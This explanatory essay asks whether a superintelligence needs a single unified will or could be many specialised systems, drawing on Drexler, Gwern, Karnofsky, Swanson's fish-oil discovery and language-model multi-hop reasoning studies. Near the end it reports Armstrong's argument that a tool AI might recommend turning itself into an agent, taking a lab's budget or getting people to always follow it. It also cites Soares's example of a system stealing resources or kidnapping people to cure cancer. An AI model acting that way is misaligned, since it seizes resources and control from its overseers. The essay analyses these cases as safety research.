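# Does a superintelligence need a single will, or could it be many specialised systems?

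## What the question asks

A superintelligence is a system, not yet built, that would outperform the best humans, or large human organisations, across nearly all cognitive tasks. Some people who write about AI expect a single agent with its own goals, which gathers knowledge and acts on it. Others expect many specialised systems, each with a limited job and no aim in common. In *The Future of AI is Many, Not One*, Singer and Garzino Demo (2026) find the single-agent picture nearly everywhere in the field: laboratories build one flagship model at a time, benchmarks score models individually, and most alignment research (the effort to make AI pursue the ends people intend) is about how to align one system. In *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026) argue that this picture of "a single, titanic mind" is almost certainly wrong. The answer affects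 forecasts of how fast AI will improve and whether one system could end up without an effective rival.

### A drug search done two ways

Suppose a disease slowly destroys the kidneys, and the clues to a treatment already exist in four places. A chemistry archive records that a shelved compound blocks a particular enzyme. A genetic database shows that people born with a faulty gene for that enzyme rarely get the disease. Hospital records show that compounds of the same chemical family harm the liver in patients who also take a common blood-pressure drug. Specialists in trial design know that a protein in the urine rises years before the kidneys fail, so a trial that measures the protein could finish in two years instead of ten. None of these facts alone points to a treatment, but together they suggest testing the shelved compound in a trial that leaves out patients on the blood-pressure drug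 and measures the protein. This is an example of integration of knowledge, which means bringing separately held facts or skills together so that they jointly change a conclusion or an action.

One agent could do the whole search. It holds the chemistry, the genetics, the hospital records and the trial methods in one memory, and has one goal, to cure the disease. It searches that memory for anything relevant, finds the enzyme in both the chemistry and the genetics, and connects the two. When a fact is missing, it orders an experiment to find it. It judges every later choice by the same goal, including what to do when money runs short.

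Separate systems could also find a cure for the disease. One screens compounds, one looks for genes that protect people from disease, one searches hospital records for side effects, and one designs trials. Each takes a request, returns a result and stops. None has curing the disease as its goal, and the screening system could equally rank compounds for a pesticide. Something still has to pass the genetic result to the screening system. That could be a human project manager, a shared database or an orchestrator, which is a component that splits a task, assigns the parts to other systems and assembles the results.

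Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, discusses a similar case, taken from the AI safety researcher Nate Soares, in which someone tells a superintelligent system to cure cancer. Soares pointed out that the instruction does not rule out stealing resources or kidnapping people to experiment on. Drexler replied that nobody does biomedical research as one task. Even a single therapy requires many distinct skills, and the people who work on it answer to managers who compare rival proposals, who in turn answer to regulators and legislatures. He found it hard to imagine developers treating all this as one job for a generic system to learn. General-purpose language models now learn chemistry, genetics and statistics in the same training run, which is more generic than Drexler had in mind, but their users mostly give them bounded jobs, which is close to what he described.

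### What counts as superintelligence

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose 2014 book *Superintelligence* set much of the vocabulary, defines a superintelligence as any intellect that greatly exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. He distinguishes three forms, which *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) quotes. A speed superintelligence "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects whose combined performance, across many general domains, far exceeds that of any current cognitive system. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and "vastly qualitatively smarter". In the drug search, a speed superintelligence would be like one researcher who could read forty years of journals in an hour. A collective superintelligence would be like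 a million very well-managed researchers, and a quality superintelligence would see a connection in the data that no human could follow without help.

The forms have different strengths. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group guide to Bostrom's chapter, says that a collective does best on work that splits into parts which can run in parallel, and that it can be improved by adding members or organising them better. Bostrom calls what a form can do by itself its direct reach, and he thinks the indirect reach of all three is the same because each could eventually build the others. The guide suggests that a fast single system could do anything a comparable collective can, at least as well, since the collective has communication overhead and can only work on tasks that split. One objection is that groups bring varied knowledge and approaches. The guide replies that one fast system could also vary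 its approach from one moment to the next, which is possible, though speed doesn't guarantee it.

The economist Glen Weyl thinks collective superintelligences already exist. In a November 2025 talk, covered in Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he gave corporations, democracies and religions as examples, because they have abilities that individual people lack. AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* says this is true only in a limited sense. A corporation can design every part of a smartphone, but no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists would probably not have come up with general relativity.

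Weyl's claim fails under a stricter definition. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report, defines a superintelligence as a system that outperforms large collectives of human experts on virtually all tasks. Its rough benchmark is tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on one problem for ten years with 2010 technology. A superintelligence would reliably do better, in perhaps a tenth of the time. For the kidney disease, that means outdoing a decade of work by an entire research field in about a year. No existing company or state can do this on virtually all tasks. Human institutions therefore prove that a group can know and do far more than any of its members, but not that a superintelligence can do without a single will.

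Bostrom's three forms and the DeepMind marker both describe a system's performance without mentioning what it wants. A collective superintelligence might have one purpose, many purposes or nothing that could be called a purpose.

### Agents, goals and a unified will

An agent is a system that chooses actions because of the outcomes it expects them to bring about. Those outcomes are its goals, and it can have them without having feelings. *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, borrows an example from Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of AI alignment. People don't say that a blender wants to blend apples, but they might if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. By this behavioural test, a system has a goal if it brings about the same outcome from many starting points and despite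 many obstacles. Yudkowsky and Soares reason similarly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. According to the review *Computers Don't Want* (2025), they argue that people can reason about an AI as though it had desires, even if it has none.

A utility function makes a goal exact. It assigns a number to every possible outcome, and the agent prefers the action with the highest expected number, which is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. Suppose compound A has a 10% chance of helping a million patients and compound B has a 60% chance of helping 100,000, and either helps nobody if it fails. If the utility function counts patients, A scores 100,000 and B scores 60,000, so the agent develops A. A different utility function might give 1 point for helping 100,000 patients and 2 points for helping a million. A then scores 0.2 and B scores 0.6, so an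 agent with the same information about the compounds develops B.

A utility function can cover as little as one afternoon's work. The screening system might have one that ranks compounds only by how tightly they bind to an enzyme. That would be a task goal, which is an aim the system has for one bounded job and drops when the job ends. A unified will, by contrast, is one standing set of goals that governs everything a system does over time, across all its jobs and parts. The single agent in the drug search has a unified will if curing the disease (or some wider aim behind it) still guides it after the trial is over.

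Some definitions of intelligence equate it with success at reaching goals, which implies that a superintelligence must be an agent of some sort, but not that it must have a unified will. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) uses the term "instrumentality thesis" for the view that intelligence is a means to whatever ends an agent has. It cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, for whom a machine's intelligence depends on how far its actions are likely to further its aims, and Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, who measure an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Genewein and colleagues, who take the Legg–Hutter measure as their theoretical reference point, describe it as an average over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Each task has its own reward, so a high score shows that a system can pursue whatever goal a task sets. A system that took up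 each goal and dropped it afterwards could score just as well as one with a lasting purpose.

### Four kinds of unity

Calling a system "one" can mean at least four things. It may have one store of knowledge, so that every part can use what any part learns. It may have one coordinator, which decides what each part does. It may have one set of goals, which all the parts serve. Or it may have one owner, a person or company with the legal right and practical power to change it or switch it off. Writers on both sides often switch between these meanings without noticing.

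A popular chatbot has one store of knowledge and one owner, but no single set of goals. The company trains one set of weights, the numbers that store a language model's knowledge, and runs many copies at once. One copy may be helping a chemist rank compounds while another helps a rival firm beat that chemist to the patent. These copies work toward opposed ends, and no copy is in charge. Training gives them all the same manners and refusals, which one could describe as a limited set of shared goals, but users decide what each copy works on.

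A car factory combines unity and division in a different way. In the Harvard Gazette's report, Weyl gives the example of kaizen, the Japanese system in which factory workers receive selected information about the wider production process and use it to improve their own step. Managers can't teach every line worker everything about building a car, so they have to guess which facts matter most to each worker. The factory has one owner and one coordinating management, but its knowledge remains spread among many people, and the workers have their own purposes, such as earning wages.

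Evans and colleagues mention both one AI that serves many humans and one human who directs many AI agents. The second arrangement may well have a single set of goals, but they are the human's. Genewein and colleagues say that a single superintelligence might consist of millions of instances acting in parallel, as today's language models do. They imagine both near-identical copies that share everything they learn and cooperate to an extreme degree, which they compare to the Borg of *Star Trek*, and a market of very diverse specialists and generalists. The Borg version has one store of knowledge and probably one set of goals, while the market version might have none of the four unities.

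These differences affect what a piece of evidence can show. If one model trained on everything finds drugs better than a set of narrow models, that supports having one store of knowledge, but it does not show whether the model needs a purpose that outlasts the request. Similarly, a company that owned every system in the drug search would have a great deal of power, but its ownership would not give the systems a shared will.

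### Three claims in one

The statement that a superintelligence needs a unified will contains three claims:

1. *Selection*: combining knowledge takes goal-directed selection. Any large body of facts allows far more combinations than anyone could examine, and only a system that is after something can pick out the ones that matter.
2. *Standing goal*: the goal that does the selecting must be lasting and broad. Goals set task by task would not be enough.
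3. *Single agent*: there must be only one such agent. Several could not do the job, or would not stay several.

The selection claim can be true while the standing-goal claim is false. An orchestrator asked to "find a treatment for this kidney disease" could use that aim to pull the four clues together, deliver a trial plan, and then drop the aim. The standing-goal claim can likewise be true while the single-agent claim is false. Five drug companies might each run an agent with a lasting and very broad goal, and the five might compete for decades without any absorbing the rest. A good argument for one claim therefore doesn't establish the next, and each needs its own test, beginning with selection.

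"Need" is also a strong word, and the best-known arguments for agents often support a weaker claim. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that AIs confined to computation in support of humans will be less intelligent, less efficient and less valuable than AIs that act on their own. This claim about which design works better could be right even if a superintelligence without a will is possible, because people might build one and then abandon it for a better design.

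Yudkowsky leans the same way as Branwen. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website for his book with Soares, says that AIs become more driven, and behave more like agents, as developers train them to be more effective. Drexler leans towards many systems: his 2019 report models superintelligence as an expanding set of services, in which agents are one product among others. He still holds this view, and *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything* (Drexler, 2025) traces people's intuitions about intelligence to the fact that every earlier example evolved biologically. The economist Robin Hanson, who debated Yudkowsky in 2008 on the speed of AI progress, also expects many systems, with improvements spread across a whole economy.

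The newer advocates of plurality differ in which claims they deny. Singer and Garzino Demo want diverse teams of AI agents, so they dispute the single-agent claim but could accept the other two. Evans and colleagues report that even a single model reasons through a debate between different perspectives. If they are right, a system that looks like one agent from the outside can contain many perspectives.

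## How knowledge can be stored and still go unused

A library can hold every fact that a discovery needs without anyone making the discovery. The information scientist Don Swanson showed this in 1986 with a medical example. He called such material "undiscovered public knowledge", which *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* explains as published findings in fields whose researchers are unaware of one another. If one literature links A to B and another links B to C, nobody learns that A may affect C unless someone reads both. The economist Friedrich Hayek had earlier described how the knowledge in an economy is scattered among many people. Swanson's facts were easier to reach, since a good medical library would have had all of them.

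### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

In people with Raynaud's syndrome, cold makes the small blood vessels of the fingers and toes close. Swanson observed that these patients tend to have unusually thick blood and platelets, the cell fragments that start clots, that stick together. He also saw in research on diet that fish oil contains a fatty acid that reduces both effects. *A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* describes how he combined the two observations into a new hypothesis, that fish oil might help people with Raynaud's.

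The argument rested on 25 articles about how fish oil changes the blood and 34 about how similar changes might help Raynaud's patients. No citation or other bibliographic clue linked the two groups, so a reader who followed the references in one would not have reached the other.

Doctors at Albany Medical College later tested the treatment. *Fish-oil dietary supplementation in patients with Raynaud's phenomenon* (1989) describes their double-blind trial, which randomly assigned 32 patients to 12 fish-oil capsules a day or an olive-oil placebo. In a 1989 note, Swanson quoted their conclusion that fish oil "may improve tolerance to cold exposure and delay the onset of vasospasm", the clamping of the vessels. The trial was small, and the doctors had their own reason to expect a benefit, since these fatty acids help blood vessels respond when tissue runs short of blood. Their result supports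 Swanson's hypothesis, but it doesn't show that doctors needed his method to reach it.

Accounts differ on how Swanson found the connection. According to *EpiphaNet*, a search on Raynaud's turned up a few reports of viscous blood and stiff red cells. This suggested looking at research on blood factors in general, where article titles led to fish oil. That is open discovery, in which the searcher starts with one topic and doesn't know what it will connect to, whereas in closed discovery the searcher starts with both topics and looks for the link. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* says that Swanson did not use open discovery in this case. If that is right, someone had already picked fish oil and Raynaud's out of everything in medicine, on a hunch, before the systematic work began. The systematic part was then fairly easy, because anyone who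 knew which two sets of articles to compare could have read all 59 articles in a couple of weeks.

### Why reading everything is not enough

Suppose one reader, or one machine, had read all of it. It would still have to work out which facts to combine, and a million facts make about 500 billion pairs. Checking one pair a second would take some 15,800 years. A computer that checked a million pairs a second would finish in under six days, but many discoveries need more than two facts. At the same rate, checking every set of three would take about 5,300 years, and checking every set of four, the number used in the kidney-disease search described earlier, would take 1.3 billion years. Judging a pair can also take much longer than a second. The pair of fish oil and Raynaud's took a clinical trial.

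So something has to select which combinations to examine, and simple mechanical rules do this badly. *Extending the mutual information measure* tested two rules on links Swanson had already found. The first ranked everything in the literature by how many intermediate terms it shared with the disease, and it placed fish oil 1,025th for Raynaud's and magnesium 166th for migraine. The second used mutual information, a measure of how much more often two terms occur together than chance would predict. It did worse, placing fish oil 1,512th and magnesium 458th. The lists mixed known links with unknown ones, so a specialist could have crossed out many entries quickly, but no laboratory would have run trials down to number 1,025.

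### What language models do with facts they have memorised

Large language models seem to remove Swanson's first obstacle, since one model can train on both literatures. The model may still not connect them, a problem researchers have studied with very simple facts.

The best-known early result is in *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023). They further trained GPT-3, an OpenAI model from 2020, on invented statements such as "the composer of *Abyssal Melodies* is Uriah Hawthorne", with 30 paraphrases of each fact. Asked questions such as who composed *Abyssal Melodies*, the model gave the right name 96.7% of the time. When it had learned a fact with the name first, it almost never produced the name from the description, and it rated the correct name no more likely than a random one. GPT-4 had a similar problem with real people. It could name a celebrity's parent 79% of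 the time, but given the parent, it named the celebrity only 33% of the time. The failure affected only facts that the model had to recall from its weights, since GPT-4 could easily reverse a statement that was in the prompt.

Later training methods mostly fix the behaviour. In *The Illusion of Latent Generalization*, Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry (2026) hid parts of each training sentence and had models fill in the gaps, which sometimes meant working out the first half from the second. On invented celebrities, accuracy in the reverse direction rose from about zero to 45% with one version of the method and 86% with another. It fell back to zero if models never had to fill in the first half during training. Inside the models, the representations of a fact and its reverse were no closer together than those of unrelated facts. The models appear to have stored two separate entries rather than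 one fact they could use in both directions, though the tests could only detect fairly simple relations between the two.

Two-hop questions come closer to Swanson's case, because they require a fact linking A to B and another linking B to C. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) invented 693 trios, such as Russ, his wife Hay, and Hay's birthplace, a city named Showing. They taught several models, including GPT-4o, all the individual facts, and gave them worked two-hop answers for 450 of the trios. Then they asked two-hop questions about the other 243, such as "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" The models recalled each individual fact perfectly. They usually answered the two-hop questions correctly when they could write out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they had to answer at once.

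The same models could sometimes answer immediately if both facts had appeared in one training document or were both in the prompt. A smaller model got about 20% right when one fact was invented and the other was real knowledge from its original training. Balesni and colleagues suggest that a model learns "Hay" as an answer when it is trained on Russ's marriage, and as a question when it is trained on Hay's birthplace, and that the answer form doesn't work as a question. Writing the name down solves this because the model can then read it as input.

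Two 2026 studies support this explanation. Karmim, Martí and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure*, trained small models on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with a friend and an enemy. The models answered 97% of questions about single facts but almost none that required combining two. Extra training on combined facts raised accuracy on two-fact questions to as much as 76%, but only for people who had appeared in such combinations. For everyone else it stayed at about 1% across all nine kinds of extra training they tried. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, traced the problem to the network's layers, which process a question in sequence. The lower layers correctly found the answer to the first step, but the upper layers had mostly learned to turn a finished answer into output and could not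 use that first answer to look up the second fact. When the researchers ran the model's signals through the same layers twice, a method called looping, the model could answer the kinds of two-fact question it had failed before.

All of these were small models or small additions to larger ones, and the newest large models do much better on real facts. In *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent (no-CoT) reasoning*, Greenblatt asked models questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to Tesla's age at death, and allowed no written reasoning. GPT-4 got 9.7% of the two-hop questions right and Gemini 3 Pro got 60%. Gemini got only 46% without the numbers from 1 to 300 added after the question. These numbers add no information, but they give the model more computation before it answers.

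In September 2026, Subramani estimated in *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning* that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could manage four or five reasoning steps without writing anything down, compared with two or three for GPT-5.6 Sol. One question led from a flag to a country, its national drink, the grain in the drink and a physicist whose first name starts with the same letters. Astra answered it correctly every time, and Sol 5% of the time. The test was informal and used 24 prompts. Subramani suspects that Astra's looped design is part of the reason, which fits what Zhang and colleagues found, but OpenAI credits greater general intelligence.

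Size alone doesn't guarantee the skill. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on a trillion tokens (fragments of text), then gave them prompts with seven short sentences stating who was born in the same year as whom. Most models did no better than guessing, which would score 33%, and the best reached about 50%.

Models can also draw a conclusion from evidence spread across many training documents, which is harder. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) describes earlier work by Treutlein and colleagues in which models inferred a value that no document stated. Suppose that three documents give an unnamed city's distances from Madrid, Berlin and Rome. The three distances together identify the city, though no single one does. Training can therefore combine some scattered knowledge without instructions to do so, at least where many documents bear on the same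 unstated fact.

These results suggest that models would find Swanson's kind of discovery difficult. Models combine facts most easily when those facts already appear together in their training texts, or appear there in many combinations. Undiscovered public knowledge consists of facts that nobody has put together. A model that has stored the facts from both fish-oil literatures would probably have to retrieve the middle term deliberately and write it down, and something would have to prompt it to try.

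A model with all the facts in its prompt still has to pick out the relevant ones. *Facts as First Class Objects*, a March 2026 paper, tested a model with 500 facts about drugs and 19 questions that each required two of them, such as the potency of the drug that inhibits two particular proteins. With all 500 facts in the prompt, the model answered 6 questions correctly (31.6%). When a retrieval system looked up only the relevant facts, the score rose to 15 (78.9%). Nineteen questions is a very small test, but the difference is large.

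### Patel's question and the daydreaming proposal

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel asked why language models, which had memorised so much, had apparently never made a major breakthrough. We would expect a person who knew a fraction as much medicine, chemistry and physics to notice connections between them. Gwern called this a puzzle in *LLM Daydreaming* (2025), because models came close to real insight when given the right hints.

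Gwern suggested that models lacked two things. Their weights are frozen after training, so they can't learn from what they work out. They also stop thinking when a task ends, whereas people go on making connections in the background, often about subjects they haven't considered for years. As a substitute, Gwern proposed a loop that runs when the model is otherwise idle:

1. Draw two concepts at random from memory.
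2. Have the model look for a connection between them that isn't obvious.
3. Have a second model, the critic, score the result for novelty, coherence and usefulness.
4. Store the good results in memory, where later draws can combine them with other things.

The last step also helps with the huge number of possible sets of three and four. Gwern thinks most useful combinations contain a pair that is interesting by itself. In the kidney-disease case, the compound that blocks the enzyme and the people who lack the enzyme make such a pair. Once the loop had stored that pair, it could add the side effects and the urine test one at a time. The loop would miss a discovery whose parts look uninteresting until all four are present.

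The loop draws pairs at random, and its critic applies the same three standards to any subject, so the design combines knowledge without pursuing an aim in the world, such as curing kidney disease. If the design works, it is because recognising a good idea is easier than having one. Most of the computation is wasted, since nearly all random pairs are useless. Gwern guessed at an upper limit of about 20 units of background computation for each unit of ordinary work, a "daydreaming tax" that few users would accept. In a discussion of *LLM Daydreaming*, one reader replied that models had already produced some insights, so the problem was unreliability rather than a fundamental inability.

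### The mathematics manuscripts of October 2026

In October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reports that the company had given the model about 4,000 problems and sorted the manuscripts into 372 groups. Most were each produced by one agent from a single prompt, according to Dent's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* (2026). Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that most results took, on average, as much computation as about three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro, a paid version of OpenAI's chatbot. OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts a day later, according to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, but this barely changes the overall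 result.

People had been more involved earlier in the year. In February, OpenAI's *First Proof submissions* (2026) presented attempts at ten research problems, at least five of them probably correct, and described manual interaction between staff and the models. In August the company published solutions to ten problems. Willison (2026) noted that mathematicians had made no progress on the main result of each for at least a decade, but complained that OpenAI had not said how many problems it had tried without success. The October release included 372 groups of results from about 4,000 problems, which gives an estimated success rate of roughly 9%.

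These results count against the idea that models need background daydreaming before they can produce new knowledge. The agent worked on a problem for some hours and stopped, without needing months of idle association or a purpose that outlasted the problem. Gwern did expect laboratories to use daydreaming to produce training data, and if OpenAI did that, the daydreaming would have contributed before anyone typed a prompt. But the simpler explanation is that a model with a task goal and enough computation can get a great deal out of its stored knowledge. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that most of the prompt behind one successful OpenAI proof was there to make the model put in the effort.

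Stating a problem also greatly narrows the search. A million facts form about 500 billion pairs, but a question that fixes one member of the pair leaves only a million to consider, which would take less than twelve days at one a second. A model can also check a mathematical proof as it goes, whereas a hypothesis about fish oil has to be tested in patients. The manuscripts are therefore weaker evidence about medicine and about connections nobody has thought to look for, the kind that interested both Swanson and Patel.

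OpenAI could choose the 4,000 problems because mathematicians had spent decades writing down what they wanted to know. In 1986, by contrast, nobody had a list of open problems that included fish oil. Sutherland thinks that experts and students spend less time on a problem once it has a reputation for being hard, so an easy solution can go unnoticed for years. A model with a prompt can find that solution, but someone first has to decide that the problem is worth three hours of computation.

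## The argument that combining knowledge takes a goal-directed agent

Deciding that a problem deserves three hours of computation is a small act of selection. Some people think that combining knowledge consists of such acts all the way through, and that only an agent can perform them. Their argument has four steps:

1. Useful combinations of facts are rare among all the possible ones.
2. To find them, a system has to choose what to attend to, what to compute and what to test.
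3. It can choose well only if it has a measure of what matters.
4. A system that chooses by such a measure is an agent.

The first step is probably right, since very few pairs of facts lead to a discovery when combined, as those about fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome did. Gwern defends the other steps in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, which argues against an idea from Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012).

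### Karnofsky's tool AI

Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was explaining why GiveWell did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. One of his complaints was that the institute assumed a very intelligent AI would be an agent. His counterexample was Google Maps, which considers several routes, scores each and displays the best one. A user who dislikes that route can change the settings or ignore it.

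Karnofsky described the difference as two sets of instructions. Both begin by calculating, from the available data, which action would maximise some parameter. A tool then reports the action and its likely results to a person, while an agent carries the action out. Most software keeps the calculation separate from the execution, so he thought programmers could build a very intelligent AI without the execution step.

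Such a tool already searches through options and ranks them by a measure, as steps two and three require. Whether that makes it an agent is partly a matter of definition, because it works out which action would have the best outcome but leaves someone else to take it. Gwern argues that the difference between such a tool and an agent matters in practice, both to customers and to how much a system can learn.

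### Why customers would prefer agents

The economic half of Gwern's case starts with the claim that people would rather buy an outcome than advice on how to get it. A traveller wants to be at the destination, and good directions are only a substitute for that. Using a tool also means waiting for people to act on its output. By Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts take up more of the total time. Suppose each round of a drug search takes ten days of AI analysis and one day for a scientist to approve the next experiment. If the analysis becomes a hundred times faster, a round takes 1.1 days instead of 11. The scientist then accounts for nearly all of that time, and no further speedup of the AI could bring a round below one day.

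Gwern's own example is high-frequency trading. If a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, the firm can never trade more than twice as fast as it does now, however good its software becomes. Human involvement may also stop improving decisions. In "advanced chess", where players use computers, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly picked from the program's suggestions. From around 2007, human mistakes increasingly decided games, and some were as trivial as a misclick.

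In a commercial example, YouTube replaced a system that predicted which video a user would watch next with one that used reinforcement learning, a method that trains a system by rewarding the results of its actions. The new system accounted for the later effects of its recommendations. According to a talk that Gwern quotes, it was the largest improvement from a single launch in two years.

This is good evidence about what companies will build. Drexler accepts the argument for fast decisions such as trading and missile defence, but he expects people to keep control of strategy, where they have time to choose among an AI's suggestions. But an argument about speed and sales can't show that a superintelligence has to be an agent. A tool that waited a day for each approval would be slower than its rivals, yet it might still meet the DeepMind benchmark for superintelligence.

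### Finding a threshold among 1,000 doses

Gwern's other objection is that a system that chooses what to look at will learn more from the same effort. This objection would hold even if nobody cared about speed.

Suppose a chemist wants the lowest dose of a compound that blocks an enzyme. There are 1,000 possible doses, every dose at or above the threshold works, and every dose below it fails. Testing them in order from the bottom could take up to 1,000 tests, and would take about 500 on average. The chemist could instead start with dose 500. If it works, the threshold is at 500 or below, and if it fails, the threshold is higher, so either result rules out half the doses. Repeatedly testing the middle of the remaining range finds the threshold within ten tests, because ten halvings can distinguish 2¹⁰ = 1,024 possibilities.

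Gwern cites the general form of this result. If a learner receives examples at random, the number it needs grows in proportion to 1/ε, where ε is the allowed error. If it chooses its examples, the number grows only with log(1/ε). Making the error a thousand times smaller therefore takes a thousand times as many random examples, but only about ten more chosen ones. This is for a very simple problem, and the gain is often smaller. For instance, in some experiments that compare several treatments, an adaptive design beats an even split by about 50%.

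The chemist's example also shows why choosing well takes a measure of what matters. Suppose a dose that fails costs £1, but a dose that works destroys a sample worth £1,000. Testing the middle of the remaining range each time destroys about five samples on average and costs roughly £5,000. Testing upwards from the lowest dose destroys only one and costs about £1,500, including some 500 failures. The method that uses fewer tests therefore costs more. Without a measure of whether to save tests or money, a system could not choose which dose to try next.

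So steps two and three hold up well here. However, the measure covers only one threshold for one compound, and it isn't used again once the chemist has the answer. The search is also so simple that it hardly counts as an agent, because the program only has to calculate where the middle is. It is the programmer who has to understand why that is a good place to test.

### The levels at which a system can choose

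Gwern finds the same kind of choice throughout machine learning, from a single calculation to experiments in the outside world.

| Level | What the system chooses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| One computation | Which parts of the input to concentrate on, and how long to keep computing | A translation model returns to the relevant words in a sentence |
| Training | Which examples to use next, and how much to adjust after each | A model trains more on the examples it gets wrong |
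| Data collection | Which new data to request | An image classifier with 99 dog photos and one cat photo asks for more cats |
| Design | The number of layers, the learning rate and other settings | One network designs another |
| The outside world | Which moves or experiments to try | A Go program plays against itself |

The Go program, DeepMind's AlphaGo, first learned to predict the moves in a collection of human games, which is a job for a tool. Playing against itself then took it from professional to superhuman strength, because it could explore positions that never came up in the human games. Gwern gives two reasons why such exploration helps so much. Most data adds little to what a system already knows, so the system has to look for the valuable examples. And when success takes a long sequence of correct actions, random data may contain no successes at all. Even a very long record of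 random robot-arm movements would probably not include a single successful grip.

These examples show that choice is useful at every level, but the meaning of "action" in them is very loose. A language model concentrates on some words in a prompt by calculating a weight for each word, using a formula it learned in training. It does not have to predict how a different weighting would affect the world. If this counts as agency, then step four is true, but every current language model is an agent whenever it processes a sentence, and this kind of agency has little to do with having a will. If agency requires choosing actions for their expected outcomes, a system can make many of the choices in the table without being an agent.

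Different systems can also make the choices. The program that selects training examples finishes before the first customer uses the model, and the program that sets the number of layers may belong to another team. Neither program needs to have the same goal as the finished product.

Critics told Karnofsky that a tool must collect information to score its options, and that collecting information is already an action. He replied that a tool can take its data as fixed and report which further data it would like and why. This works in the chemist's case. The tool names a dose, the chemist tests it and reports the result, and they find the threshold after ten rounds. At one round a day, that takes ten days, while testing the doses in order could take almost three years, so nearly all the gain comes from choosing the tests rather than from being able to run them.

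This arrangement fails when there are millions of choices, as in training. It would also be tedious for routine experiments. Karnofsky suggested that people could let a system skip review for particular kinds of request once these had proved safe. Gwern's economic argument implies that people would keep exempting more kinds of request until the system was hardly a tool any more.

### What the inclusion proof shows

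Gwern also gives a short proof that agents are at least as good as tools. An agent can choose only to answer questions, in which case it behaves as a tool. It can therefore do everything a tool can, so its best option is never worse than a tool's, and is better when taking actions helps.

The proof allows a tie, as Gwern acknowledges, so it can't show that agents are ever more intelligent. It also compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and training may not produce either. Gwern adds that the agent needs enough data to learn when to stop acting, and a long enough horizon for exploration to pay off. These conditions can be hard to meet, because a system that chooses among ten actions at each of ten steps has ten billion possible sequences to learn about, while one that can only answer has none. Gwern concedes that agents are harder to build and may need much more computation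 to train, but expects their advantage to grow as computers get bigger and tasks get harder.

The proof is also limited because it covers which actions are open to a system but not how long the system's goals last. An agent that is free to run any experiment for one afternoon, and then stops, satisfies the proof as fully as one that has wanted to cure kidney disease for twenty years.

### Translation as a counterexample

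Drexler uses machine translation to argue that broad knowledge need not bring broad goals. A translation system only turns one piece of text into another, but to do this very well it would need to know about psychology, history, chemistry, sport and the many other subjects people write about. Drexler argues that if developers optimise the system for both quality and efficiency, it will devote all its computation to translating, because time spent on anything else would be wasted. Such a system could have superintelligent knowledge of the world without having any plans for the world.

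Later systems have made the example more persuasive. Drexler originally expected specialised systems to provide specialised services, but four years later, in *Reframing Superintelligence + LLMs + 4 years*, he noted that a single language model can translate, summarise, write code and answer medical questions. Such a model's goal comes from whichever job it is given.

A translator has to select which knowledge to use, drawing on finance for one meaning of "bank" and on rivers for another, but it doesn't need a goal that lasts beyond the sentence. The example is therefore consistent with the claim that combining knowledge takes selection, but counts against the claim that selection takes a standing goal.

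Translation is also an easy case, because the text arrives complete, the translator rarely has to find out anything new, and nothing in the world changes while it works. A search for a kidney drug has none of these advantages. Drexler himself says it is an open question how many other tasks resemble translation.

### Plans that recommend an agent

Stuart Armstrong, an AI safety researcher, doubts that a tool would remain a tool even if its makers wanted it to. In *Tools want to become agents*, he imagines asking one how best to achieve some goal with its owner's resources. One of those resources is the AI itself, which may be more capable than anything else the owner could use. So for almost any goal, the best plan is to turn the tool into an agent with that goal, and the smarter the tool, the better the plan. In the drug search, the tool might recommend that the company give it the laboratory's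 budget and let it order the experiments.

The plan could also be less explicit. It could be a complicated proposal that makes the tool an agent as a side effect, or it could lead people to consult the tool constantly and always do what it says.

A commenter objected that a tool told to do a job and stop would not create an agent that carried on, just as Google Maps doesn't direct people to places they didn't ask for. Armstrong replied that telling a tool to suggest a plan and then stop doesn't limit what the plan contains. His reply seems right, but he admitted that he could only be sure of his claim in a toy setting, and that showing how far it applied to real systems would take much more work.

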